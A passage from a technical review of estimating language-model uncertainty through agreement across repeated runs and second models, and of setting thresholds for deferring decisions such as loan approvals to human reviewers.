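The calculation shows that a preference exists, but not what caused it. Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training as possible causes, but they tested neither. The evidence for misconceptions is indirect. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined graduate science questions on which every model in a panel gave the same wrong answer, and found that they were all applying the same convention or rule of thumb. The models may have learned it from similar texts, but a tempting wrong option in the question could also explain the agreement. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without a particular misconception in the data, then count the repeated errors in each.

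Another proposed cause is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to give answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Ding suggests that this can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Althoubi cites work by Saha et al. (2026) in which reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, narrowed the range of reasoning a model explored. That study removed all incorrect responses, so it does not show whether errors became more alike. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's experiments show that rewarding a clear majority concentrates a model's answers, but few developers train models mainly for agreement.

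The best controlled evidence comes from Althoubi, who compared the same model with and without reasoning at the time of answering. Wrong runs gave the same answer more often with reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it. On GPQA Diamond, both modes had the same four options in the same order, so a fixed preference for certain positions cannot explain the increase in agreement. Such a preference can still cause errors in either mode, as Ding's test with reordered options indicated.

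Some repeated errors may be right answers to flawed questions. Ding considered this likely for a minority of GPQA questions. It could also affect the finding about model size. Suppose 50 questions in a large set have a wrong listed answer. A weak model might give scattered answers to many of them, while a strong one would give the true answer every time and be marked as making 50 repeated errors. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades against human grades and found only one disagreement, but that check did not test whether the listed answers were right. Nobody has measured how much of the size effect comes from flawed questions.

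### Using a second model to check the answer

Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely repeated the same errors, so they used a second model to look for them. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe turns its hidden states into an error score, $s_2$. The final score combines this with $s_1$, the score from a probe on the first model:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2$$

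The weight $\lambda$ is the value that works best on a separate set of questions. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other, and by 0.01 to 0.08 when they were trained and tested on the same set.

The choice of second model made a large difference. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone detected that model's repeated errors on SciQ with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Qwen2.5-3B raised this to 0.836, and adding Llama 3.2 3B instead raised it to 0.845. Much larger models raised it further, to 0.869 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.879 for Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing useful. Part of the gain probably comes from the larger model's greater knowledge. If so, the user might do better to have the larger model answer the questions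 itself.

A probe needs access to hidden states and training examples with known right and wrong answers. A lender cannot usually read the hidden states of a hosted model, but it could copy the model's verdict into an open model and probe that one. In the SciQ test, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874. The tests used short factual questions, so it is unknown whether this would work on loan files.

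Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a method that needs no training. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a program calculates how improbable the second model finds it. For an answer of $T$ tokens, where the second model gives token $t$ a probability of $q_t$, the score is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\right)$$

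A one-token answer has a perplexity of 20 if the second model gives it a probability of 0.05, and 1.25 if the probability is 0.8. In one example, Llama-3-8B generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (the correct year is 1941), and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, but Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.89. Gorbett and Jana used models with at most 8 billion weights. They note that methods that generate additional answers can achieve a higher AUROC but require much more computation.

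### Comparing answers from several models

A system can also have several models answer the same question and compare the results. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add the spread within one model to its disagreement with others. Let $S$ be the average similarity among the model's own answers and $R$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Their total score is

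$$\underbrace{(1-S)}_{\text{spread within the model}} + \underbrace{(S-R)}_{\text{disagreement with other models}} = 1-R$$

Suppose one model refuses a loan in all ten runs, while two of four other models always refuse it and two always approve it. If matching verdicts have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, $S$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.5. The spread within the model is zero, but the total score is 0.5. $S$ cancels out of the total, so the total depends only on how well the first model's answers match the others'.

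Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, so both methods used ten runs. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights and came from different companies. Averaged over the five models, the total score had a higher AUROC than spread alone on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on a translation task. In a separate test on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

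Better ranking did not always lead to better decisions. When the system declined the 20% of questions with the highest scores, accuracy on the remaining HotpotQA questions was 69.2%, compared with 66.2% using spread alone. Accuracy was slightly lower than with spread alone on GSM8K (54.2% against 54.8%) and also lower on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (73.0% against 75.0%). Disagreement between models worked best when a question had one right answer and the models erred in different ways. If several answers were acceptable, the models could all be right and still disagree.

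Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers with the least spread, where repeated errors are most likely. Even there, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. Some earlier methods save money by consulting a second model only when the first model's runs disagree, but that rule skips the unanimous cases, where a second model was most useful.

### Asking again with evidence against the answer

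Asking the model to reconsider is another possible check. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous medical answers. Adding retrieved documents with evidence against the model's answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the effect depended on the content of the evidence.

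Even so, this check would miss most of the errors. Suppose 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, matching the error rate on one of the three question sets. If the evidence changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, the check flags about 27 errors and 35 correct answers. Sending all 62 to a doctor would leave an error rate of 11.4% among the rest, down from 13.4% for the full set. The effect also varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

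### How often do models share an error?

A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Errors were also strongly correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to a loan decision than answering exam questions is.

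Errors can overlap even more in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a lone correct answer, but a system could catch nearly all of the panel's errors by deferring every case on which any model disagrees. It might also defer many cases that the majority gets right.

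The overlap seems much smaller on maths problems. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that a panel of four models was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer to 3.0% of the questions. The overlap is larger for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and it puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of that correlation may come from unlikely outcomes, which make all reasonable forecasts wrong in the same direction.

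Tan and colleagues' figure for shared errors looks very different from Kim and colleagues'. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same one. The two studies measured different things:

| | Kim and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions included | Both models are wrong | The first model repeats an error |
| Can the second model be right? | No | Yes |
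| What counts as a match | The same wrong option in one answer each | The same wrong answer throughout both models' runs |
| Type of answer | Multiple choice | Free text |
| Models compared | All pairs of 71 models | One pair, with a much larger second model |

Three conditions have to hold before a question counts towards the 9.6%. The second model must be wrong, it must give the same wrong answer as the first, and it must repeat that answer in every run. Suppose it is wrong on 40% of the first model's repeated errors, gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeats it in every run in 40% of the cases that remain. The share is then

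$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.096$$

The first and last of these numbers are invented, but the example shows that a 60% match between wrong answers can occur alongside a 9.6% overlap of repeated errors. The difference between free text and multiple choice probably widens the gap further, because two models are less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance without a list of options.

A lender can't tell from either figure how many repeated errors a second model would expose. In the invented example, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the first model's repeated errors, so the two disagree on the other 76%. If the second model were wrong on 80% of those cases, with the same 60% match, the two would disagree on only 52%. The lender also needs to know how often the second model disagrees when the first is right, because each of those cases would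 go to a loan officer unnecessarily.

In the earlier population of 100 files, deferring the split cases left 75 files with 15 errors, or 20%. Suppose a second model disagrees with the first on ten of those errors and on six of the 60 right answers. Deferring those 16 files as well leaves 59 with five errors, or 8%. If the second model shares more of the first model's errors and disagrees on only five of them, deferral leaves 64 files with ten errors, or 16%. The lender can find out which case is closer to its own by running the second model on old files where the first model's runs all agreed.

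## How many runs are needed, and what should vary between them?

An answer's share of ten runs is an estimate of the model's probability of giving that answer. If the true probability is $p$ and the $K$ runs are independent, the standard error of the share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

If a model has a probability of $p = 0.7$ of approving a loan, the standard error of the observed approval rate is 0.14 for ten runs and 0.06 for 50. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If seven of ten runs approve the loan, a 95% confidence interval for the model's probability of approving it is about 0.40 to 0.89. If 35 of 50 approve it, the interval is 0.56 to 0.81.

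The error matters most near the deferral threshold. Suppose a lender's system decides a file itself when at least 80% of runs agree and sends the rest to a loan officer. A file that the model would approve 70% of the time should go to the officer, but by chance it reaches the threshold 38% of the time with ten runs and 8% of the time with 50. A file that the model would approve 95% of the time falls below the threshold in only about 1% of ten-run series, so ten runs are enough.

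The formula fails if one run can influence another. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* describes a small test of four chatbots that at first left their memory feature on, which made the answers artificially consistent across conversations. Each run needs a fresh conversation with memory switched off.

### What unanimous runs prove

When all the runs agree, the formula gives an error of zero, which is misleading. A better approach is to find how likely a different answer could be without making the unanimous result surprising. If each run has a chance $q$ of giving a different answer, $K$ identical answers in a row have a probability of $(1-q)^K$. Setting that to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

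$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

| Identical answers | Chance per run of a different answer could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

A short series of runs can easily miss an occasional error. The same engineer asked Gemini 3 Flash five times for the total playing time of a Finnish basketball league's season. One outlier was off by almost 30%, and the engineer noted that four runs might have missed it. An answer that a model gives one time in five will be missing from about a third of five-run series.

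These limits treat each file as if nothing were known about the others. If the model consistently gives the same verdict on most files, a file with unanimous runs is probably one of them. Suppose the model always gives the same verdict on 80% of files and splits 70–30 on the rest. Five runs will be unanimous on about 17% of the files where it splits, so those files will make up only 4% of all files with unanimous runs. With ten runs, that share drops to under 1%. The lender can estimate such proportions by running the model many times on a sample of old files.

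### Repeated runs in code evaluation

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repetition changes a result. Sixteen models attempted 99 recent programming problems, using two prompts and five runs per prompt at a temperature of 0.3. An automatic judge tested each of the 15,840 programs. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on 79.7% of the problems.

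Their question was how precisely such a test measures a model's overall score. The score would change with a different set of problems or with different random draws. For $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each, its variance is

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in the chance of passing from one problem to another, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term. For the median model, $\mu_w$ was about a third of $\sigma_b^2$, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Five runs already narrow it by about 11%. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, to estimate the two terms, and then spending the remaining budget on more problems.

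A lender who tests a system on a hundred old loan files, running each ten times, does not have a thousand independent tests, because runs on the same file tend to succeed or fail together. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs per model and prompt as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems.

Repetition may still be useful for judging a single case. Much of the luck in individual runs cancels out in an average over 99 problems, but a lender judging one applicant has nothing to average over, and the spread between runs is what the lender wants to measure. The 79.7% figure suggests that most of the information from repetition may come from a minority of cases. It doesn't measure agreement, though, because five failures could be five different wrong programs. It also depends on the low temperature and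 on how many problems were moderately difficult.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) showed that they often were not. The researchers ran five models, now old, ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. With example questions in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation questions but only 50% of college maths questions. The wording of its maths answers was never identical across all ten runs. A small Llama model gave identical results on the researchers' own hardware, without the techniques that commercial services use to save time, which suggests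 that those techniques were partly responsible for the variation.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

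Rounding makes repeated runs differ only when the computer adds numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums. The same loan file can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The differences usually affect only the last digits, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too.

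Engineers can remove this variation. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published calculation routines that give the same result whatever the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt them. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another method for deterministic serving, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines whether further training can prevent the token reversals. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation, because a seed controls only the random draws.

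The variation that remains at temperature zero is a poor measure of doubt. A model that gives "approve" a score of 2 and "refuse" a score of 1 will refuse the loan 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. At zero, it approves every time, with agreement of 1.0, because rounding differences are far too small to close the gap between the scores. Rounding can, however, tip a near-tie between "The applicant" and "This applicant", which changes the text of a report without reflecting any doubt about the loan.

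The amount of variation also depends on things unrelated to the file. It can change with the server's traffic, and it would disappear if the provider installed deterministic software, even though the model itself would be the same. Atil and colleagues found less agreement between runs when outputs were longer, perhaps because each additional token is another chance for a near-tie. They also found that, when prompts included examples, models' answers were more consistent on tasks where the models were more accurate. But they compared whole tasks, so this does not show that variation can identify the wrong answers within one task.

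### How temperature changes the score

Changing the temperature changes how often runs agree, even though the model's weights and the applicant's file stay the same. For the model with scores of 2 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance that ten runs all approve the loan from 4% to 28%. A lender who used the same deferral threshold at both temperatures would therefore send different files to a loan officer.

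When the model chooses directly between two verdicts, the effect is predictable. If the probability of "approve" is $p$ at temperature $T$, its probability $p'$ at temperature $T'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{T/T'}$$

With unlimited runs, changing the temperature would shift every file's agreement in a known way but keep the files in the same order, so it would affect calibration but not ranking. With ten runs, ranking gets worse at low temperatures because many files with different probabilities all get an agreement of 1.0. The known relationship between temperature and agreement does not hold when the model reasons before answering, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning and can change which verdict is most common. Very high temperatures also cause errors, such as the nonsensical answers that Kuhn and colleagues saw at 1.5.

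Some providers restrict the temperature setting. Zhou and colleagues could not set a temperature for OpenAI's o4-mini, and claude-opus-5 does not accept a temperature of zero. The lender can still run old files repeatedly under the provider's settings, record how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement, and use that record to set the threshold. It has to repeat this when the provider changes the model or its settings. If the runs agree on nearly every file, the threshold will separate few files from the rest, and the lender needs another source of variation.

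### Rewording and reordering

Changing the prompt between runs can show whether a verdict depends on details that should not matter.

| What changes between runs | What disagreement can expose | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the random draws | How evenly the model's answers divide under one prompt | Use the same temperature throughout |
| Wording of the question | Dependence on phrasing | Check that the meaning is the same |
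| Order of the answer options | A preference for certain positions or letters | Count answers by content, not by letter |
| Order of the evidence | Extra weight on what comes first or last | Keep sequences of events understandable |

To separate the effect of wording from random variation, the lender has to run each wording more than once. Suppose one version of a loan file gets five approvals in five runs and another gets one in five. Overall, six of ten runs approve the loan, the same as if each version had received three approvals. The variance of the verdicts divides into two parts:

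$$\underbrace{0.6 \times 0.4}_{\text{total } = 0.24} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}_{\text{within wordings } = 0.08} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4^2 + 0.4^2)}_{\text{between wordings } = 0.16}$$

Two-thirds of the variance comes from the wording. If each version had received three approvals, none of the variance would come from the wording. The lender might rewrite the form in the first case and look more closely at the applicant in the second. With only five runs per version, however, some of the difference between wordings will be due to chance.

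In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this kind of decomposition for written answers and ask how to divide a fixed number of runs. Six runs could be six repeats of one wording, three repeats of each of two, two repeats of each of three, or one run of each of six. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, they report that spreading runs over paraphrases made the uncertainty score better at predicting errors, without reducing accuracy. They call this better calibration, but they measured AUROC, which is how well the score ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

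A newer comparison found a smaller and less consistent benefit from rewording the question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of open-ended questions. Each method used five answers at a temperature of 1. Nine methods that repeated the original question had average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78. Two methods that used the original question and four rewordings averaged 0.78 and 0.76.

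The better of the two rewording methods, SPUQ, measures how closely the answers to the reworded questions match the original answer, giving more weight to rewordings that are closer to the original question. For GPT-5-mini, it had the highest AUROC of the eleven methods on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on CoQA it scored 0.72, against 0.76 for the best method using plain repetition. Some of these differences come from how each method compares answers. The most similar method without rewording uses the same type of similarity score and averaged 0.765, against SPUQ's 0.776. Rewording may help a little, but the choice of similarity measure matters about as much.

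Wang and Zhang, like Cox and colleagues, link disagreement between runs with the same wording mainly to aleatoric uncertainty, and sensitivity to changes in wording to epistemic uncertainty. These labels are approximate, since runs with the same wording can also disagree because of a gap in the model's knowledge.

Average scores can hide the effect of wording on individual cases. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) varied the general instructions given to each model and found that average accuracy typically moved by 0.63 to 2.63 points, depending on the model. But average accuracy stays the same if a new instruction corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, so a lender needs to know which files got a different answer.

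Reordering the options can reveal sensitivity to order that repeated runs with a fixed order would miss. If the lender rotates the options so that each comes first equally often and counts answers by content, agreement for the model that chooses the first of four options 80% of the time drops from about 0.8 to about 0.25. Ding's test with reordered options showed that real models can be sensitive to order too.

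Neither Wang and Zhang nor Cox and colleagues included the order of evidence in their comparisons. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed accuracy substantially, even for very large models, but reordering the facts of a case may have a different effect. A lender could test this by putting the missed payment first in half the runs and the steady salary first in the other half. Adding more runs with the facts in the same order would not reveal whether the order affects the verdict.

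### Stopping early when the runs agree

Ten runs use roughly ten times as much compute as one, and many cases are clear after three or four. The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to stop once the remaining ones cannot change the winning answer, as *EMS* (2026) proposes for votes among several models. If ten runs are planned, they can stop at 6–0 because only four remain.

Other rules stop sooner by accepting some risk. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a widely used one, from work by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023). With a confidence requirement of 95%, it works as follows:

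1. After each run, the program counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and the runner-up, $v_2$.
2. It assumes that, before any votes, every possible long-run split between those two answers is equally likely. The votes then give the leader's true share a Beta$(v_1+1, v_2+1)$ distribution.
3. It calculates the probability that this share is above one half.
4. It stops if the probability exceeds 95%, and otherwise requests another run until it reaches the maximum number.

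Three matching answers give a probability of 93.8%, so the program continues. A fourth raises it to 96.9%, and the program stops. If one early run gives a different answer, the program stops when the leading answer is ahead by six votes to one, which gives 96.5%.

An even simpler rule is to stop sampling when the last few answers are all the same. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with several others on 80 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, using the same 16 stored runs of Qwen2.5-7B for every rule.

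| Rule | Average runs, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Average runs, MATH | Accuracy, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 runs | 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% |
| Stop after two matching answers in a row | 2.77 | 88.8% | 3.67 | 70.0% |
| Stop after three in a row | 4.26 | 88.8% | 6.04 | 73.8% |
| Stop after four in a row | 6.34 | 88.8% | 8.66 | 73.8% |

Stopping once three answers matched saved 73% of the runs on GSM8K and 62% on MATH with no loss of accuracy, although 80 problems are too few to rule out a small loss. In Ding's simulation, stopping at a consensus similarly took about 20 runs instead of 50. Stronger guarantees require more runs. The test by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan that checks the votes after every run used an average of 15.8 of the 16 available runs on both GSM8K and MATH.

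Liu and colleagues also designed a rule that can decline a problem when the votes look too close to settle within the budget. On MATH, it used 7.76 runs on average and answered half the problems, 82.5% of them correctly. But the majority answer would have been right on 26 of the 40 problems it declined, and the confidence interval for its accuracy overlapped with that of the full vote.

Most of these rules aim to find the most common answer in as few runs as possible, which requires less evidence than measuring agreement. If each run has a 70% chance of approving a file, there is a 24% chance that the first four runs all approve it. The program would then stop and record agreement of 1.0 for a file that should have gone to a loan officer. After four identical answers, the chance that the next run will differ could still be as high as 53%.

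A lender who uses agreement to decide whether to defer should stop early only when the remaining runs cannot change that decision. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), a paper about sensors rather than language models, calls this curtailment. With ten planned runs and a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts an answer as soon as it has eight votes. It defers the file as soon as no answer can reach eight, for example after three approvals and three refusals. The result is the same as with all ten runs, but stopping early saves only two runs when they all agree.

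Stopping early also saves less when the planned number of runs is already low. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that stopping after two runs instead of five reduces the cost of a prompt by a factor of 2.5 at most. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes methods that share a budget across many cases and give more runs to the uncertain ones. Waiting for each result before requesting the next also takes longer than requesting all the runs at once, and that delay may matter more to a nurse than the cost.

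The lender can choose the number of runs by replaying stored answers, as Liu and colleagues did. It runs the model 50 times on each old file, draws random subsets of five, ten and 20 runs, and checks which files it would defer using each subset. If it would defer nearly the same files with ten runs as with 50, ten are enough for that threshold and mix of cases.

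## At what level of disagreement should a decision go to a person?

The deferral thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. To justify a threshold, a lender has to weigh the cost of a wrong automated decision against the cost of a loan officer's time. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern recognition systems.

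### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

Let $p$ be the chance that the system's answer to a case is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a review. If the system decides, the expected cost is $pC_e$. If a person who never errs decides, the cost is $C_r$. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs $C_e = 10$ and a review costs $C_r = 1$, the lender should defer every file with more than a 10% chance of error to a loan officer. But loan officers also make mistakes. If the officer errs on a share $q$ of the deferred files, the full cost of a review is $C_r + qC_e$, and the limit rises to $C_r/C_e + q$. If the officer errs 4% of the time, the limit is 14%.

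*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own review cost. If an applicant's foreign tax papers take the officer three times as long to read, the limit for that file is 34%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with two possible answers, review makes sense only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

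The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender 20, turning away a good applicant costs 5, and a review by an officer who never errs costs 1. If $r$ is the probability that the applicant will repay, the expected costs are

$$\text{approve: } 20(1-r), \qquad \text{refuse: } 5r, \qquad \text{review: } 1$$

Approval is cheapest when $r$ is above 0.95, refusal when it is below 0.20, and review anywhere in between. The system may therefore refuse an applicant with up to a 20% chance of being wrong, but it may approve one only if that chance is below 5%. A lender with these costs needs separate deferral thresholds for approvals and refusals. (In triage, sending a sick patient home and sending a healthy one to hospital also have very different costs.)

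### From agreement to a chance of error

Chow's rule requires the probability that an answer is wrong, which agreement between runs does not measure. Chow showed that when these probabilities are exact, the share of cases declined at each threshold is enough to calculate the error rate. The same calculation doesn't work with agreement. In the earlier example of a new branch, selective risk rose from 20% to 47% while the distribution of agreement stayed the same.

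*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. Fortunately, the lender needs less than that. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the decision depends only on which side of the limit a case falls. With a limit of 10%, a file with a 2% chance of error and one with a 7% chance get the same treatment. The lender can find where agreement crosses the limit as follows:

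1. It collects old files that resemble future ones and have known right answers.
2. It runs the model on each file with the prompt, temperature and number of runs that it will use in practice.
3. It calculates the error rate of the majority answer at each level of agreement.
4. It lets the system decide the levels where the error rate is below the limit, and defers the rest.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 files with ten runs each. An error costs 10 and a review costs 1. The last two columns give the total cost if the system decides every file at that row's level of agreement or higher.

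| Agreement | Files | Wrong | Error rate | Total cost, officer never errs | Total cost, officer errs 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 700 | 860 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 18 | 12% | 730 | 830 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 830 | 890 |
| 0.7 or less | 150 | 60 | 40% | 1,280 | 1,280 |

If the officer never errs, the limit is 10% and the cheapest policy is to automate only the unanimous files. If the officer errs 4% of the time, the limit is 14%, so the system should also decide the files with agreement of 0.9. Sending every file to the officer would cost 1,000 in the first case and 1,400 in the second.

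The limit applies to the error rate at each level of agreement, not to the average across all files the system decides. If the system decides every file with agreement of at least 0.8, its selective risk (the error rate across those files) is 68/850, or 8%. That is below the 10% limit only because the average includes 600 unanimous files with few errors. The system is wrong on 20% of the files at 0.8, and reviewing each of those would cost less than letting the system decide it.

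The error rates in such a table are estimates. The 0.9 row has 18 errors in 150 files, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 18%, so these files don't establish whether the true rate is above or below either limit. The table may also hide differences between verdicts. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* compared a single threshold with separate ones for each class, using remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between errors and declined cases when the estimated probabilities were inaccurate. For the lender, that would mean one table for files the model approves and another for files it refuses.

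### A test with entropy as the threshold

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used the spread across repeated runs to decide when to decline a case. They gave 130 tasks to each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 520 cases. The tasks were 50 maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model ran each task five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the system declined any case where the entropy across the five runs exceeded a threshold.

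All five runs agreed in 421 cases, and their answer was wrong in 40 (9.5%). In the other 99 cases, the majority answer was wrong in 61 (61.6%). If an error cost ten times as much as a review, automation would be worthwhile only at error rates below 10%. The unanimous answers fall just under that threshold, but the confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 7% to 13%. Sending the other 99 cases to a person would catch 61 of the 101 errors, but 38 right answers would be reviewed unnecessarily.

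Coverage and accuracy were the same at every threshold from 0 to 0.5, which Arana and colleagues take as a sign that the threshold needs little tuning. The plateau occurs because, with five runs, the smallest possible entropy above zero is just over 0.5 nats, which comes from a four-to-one split. Raising the threshold to 0.6 accepts the four-to-one splits, which increases coverage from 81.0% to 94.2% but lowers accuracy from 90.5% to 84.2%. These figures imply that the majority answer was wrong in more than half of the four-to-one splits, despite agreement of 0.8.

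The results also depended heavily on the task. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.96 for the constrained instructions but only 0.66 for multiple-choice questions and 0.68 for maths. For the constrained instructions, the program checked whether each text met the constraint and measured the spread of passes and fails, rather than comparing the texts themselves. A lender has no such automatic check for a loan decision.

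Arana and colleagues also tried an alternative to deferring to a person. When the runs disagreed, they asked the model again and told it to reason step by step. This raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3% and used 22% fewer tokens than asking again in every case, which had a reported accuracy of 100%. By Chow's reasoning, a review that is so accurate and uses so few tokens should handle every case.

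### How many labelled cases does a guarantee need?

Suppose the lender wants to be 95% confident that the system is wrong on at most 1% of the files it decides. The earlier calculation for unanimous runs applies here, with files in place of runs, so the lender needs 299 decided files with no errors. With one error, it needs 473. Deferred files don't count towards the total, so a system that decides 60% of its files needs about 500 labelled files to produce 299 decided ones.

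Those figures assume that the lender fixed the threshold in advance. If it tries several and keeps the best, one of them may look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this with a procedure that takes a target error rate and a permitted chance of failure, $\delta$:

1. The program sorts the $m$ labelled cases by confidence score and sets a trial threshold in the middle.
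2. It counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible.
3. If that bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold. Otherwise it tries a stricter one.
4. It repeats this about $\log_2 m$ times, and divides $\delta$ by the number of trials so that the total chance of failure stays within $\delta$.

With 1,000 labelled files there are ten trials, so if $\delta$ is 5%, each trial may fail only 0.5% of the time. Certifying a 1% error rate then requires 528 accepted files with no errors instead of 299.

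On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the procedure kept the error rate below both targets reported here, with $\delta$ at 0.1%. For a 1% target, the network classified 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong. For a 5% target, it classified 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

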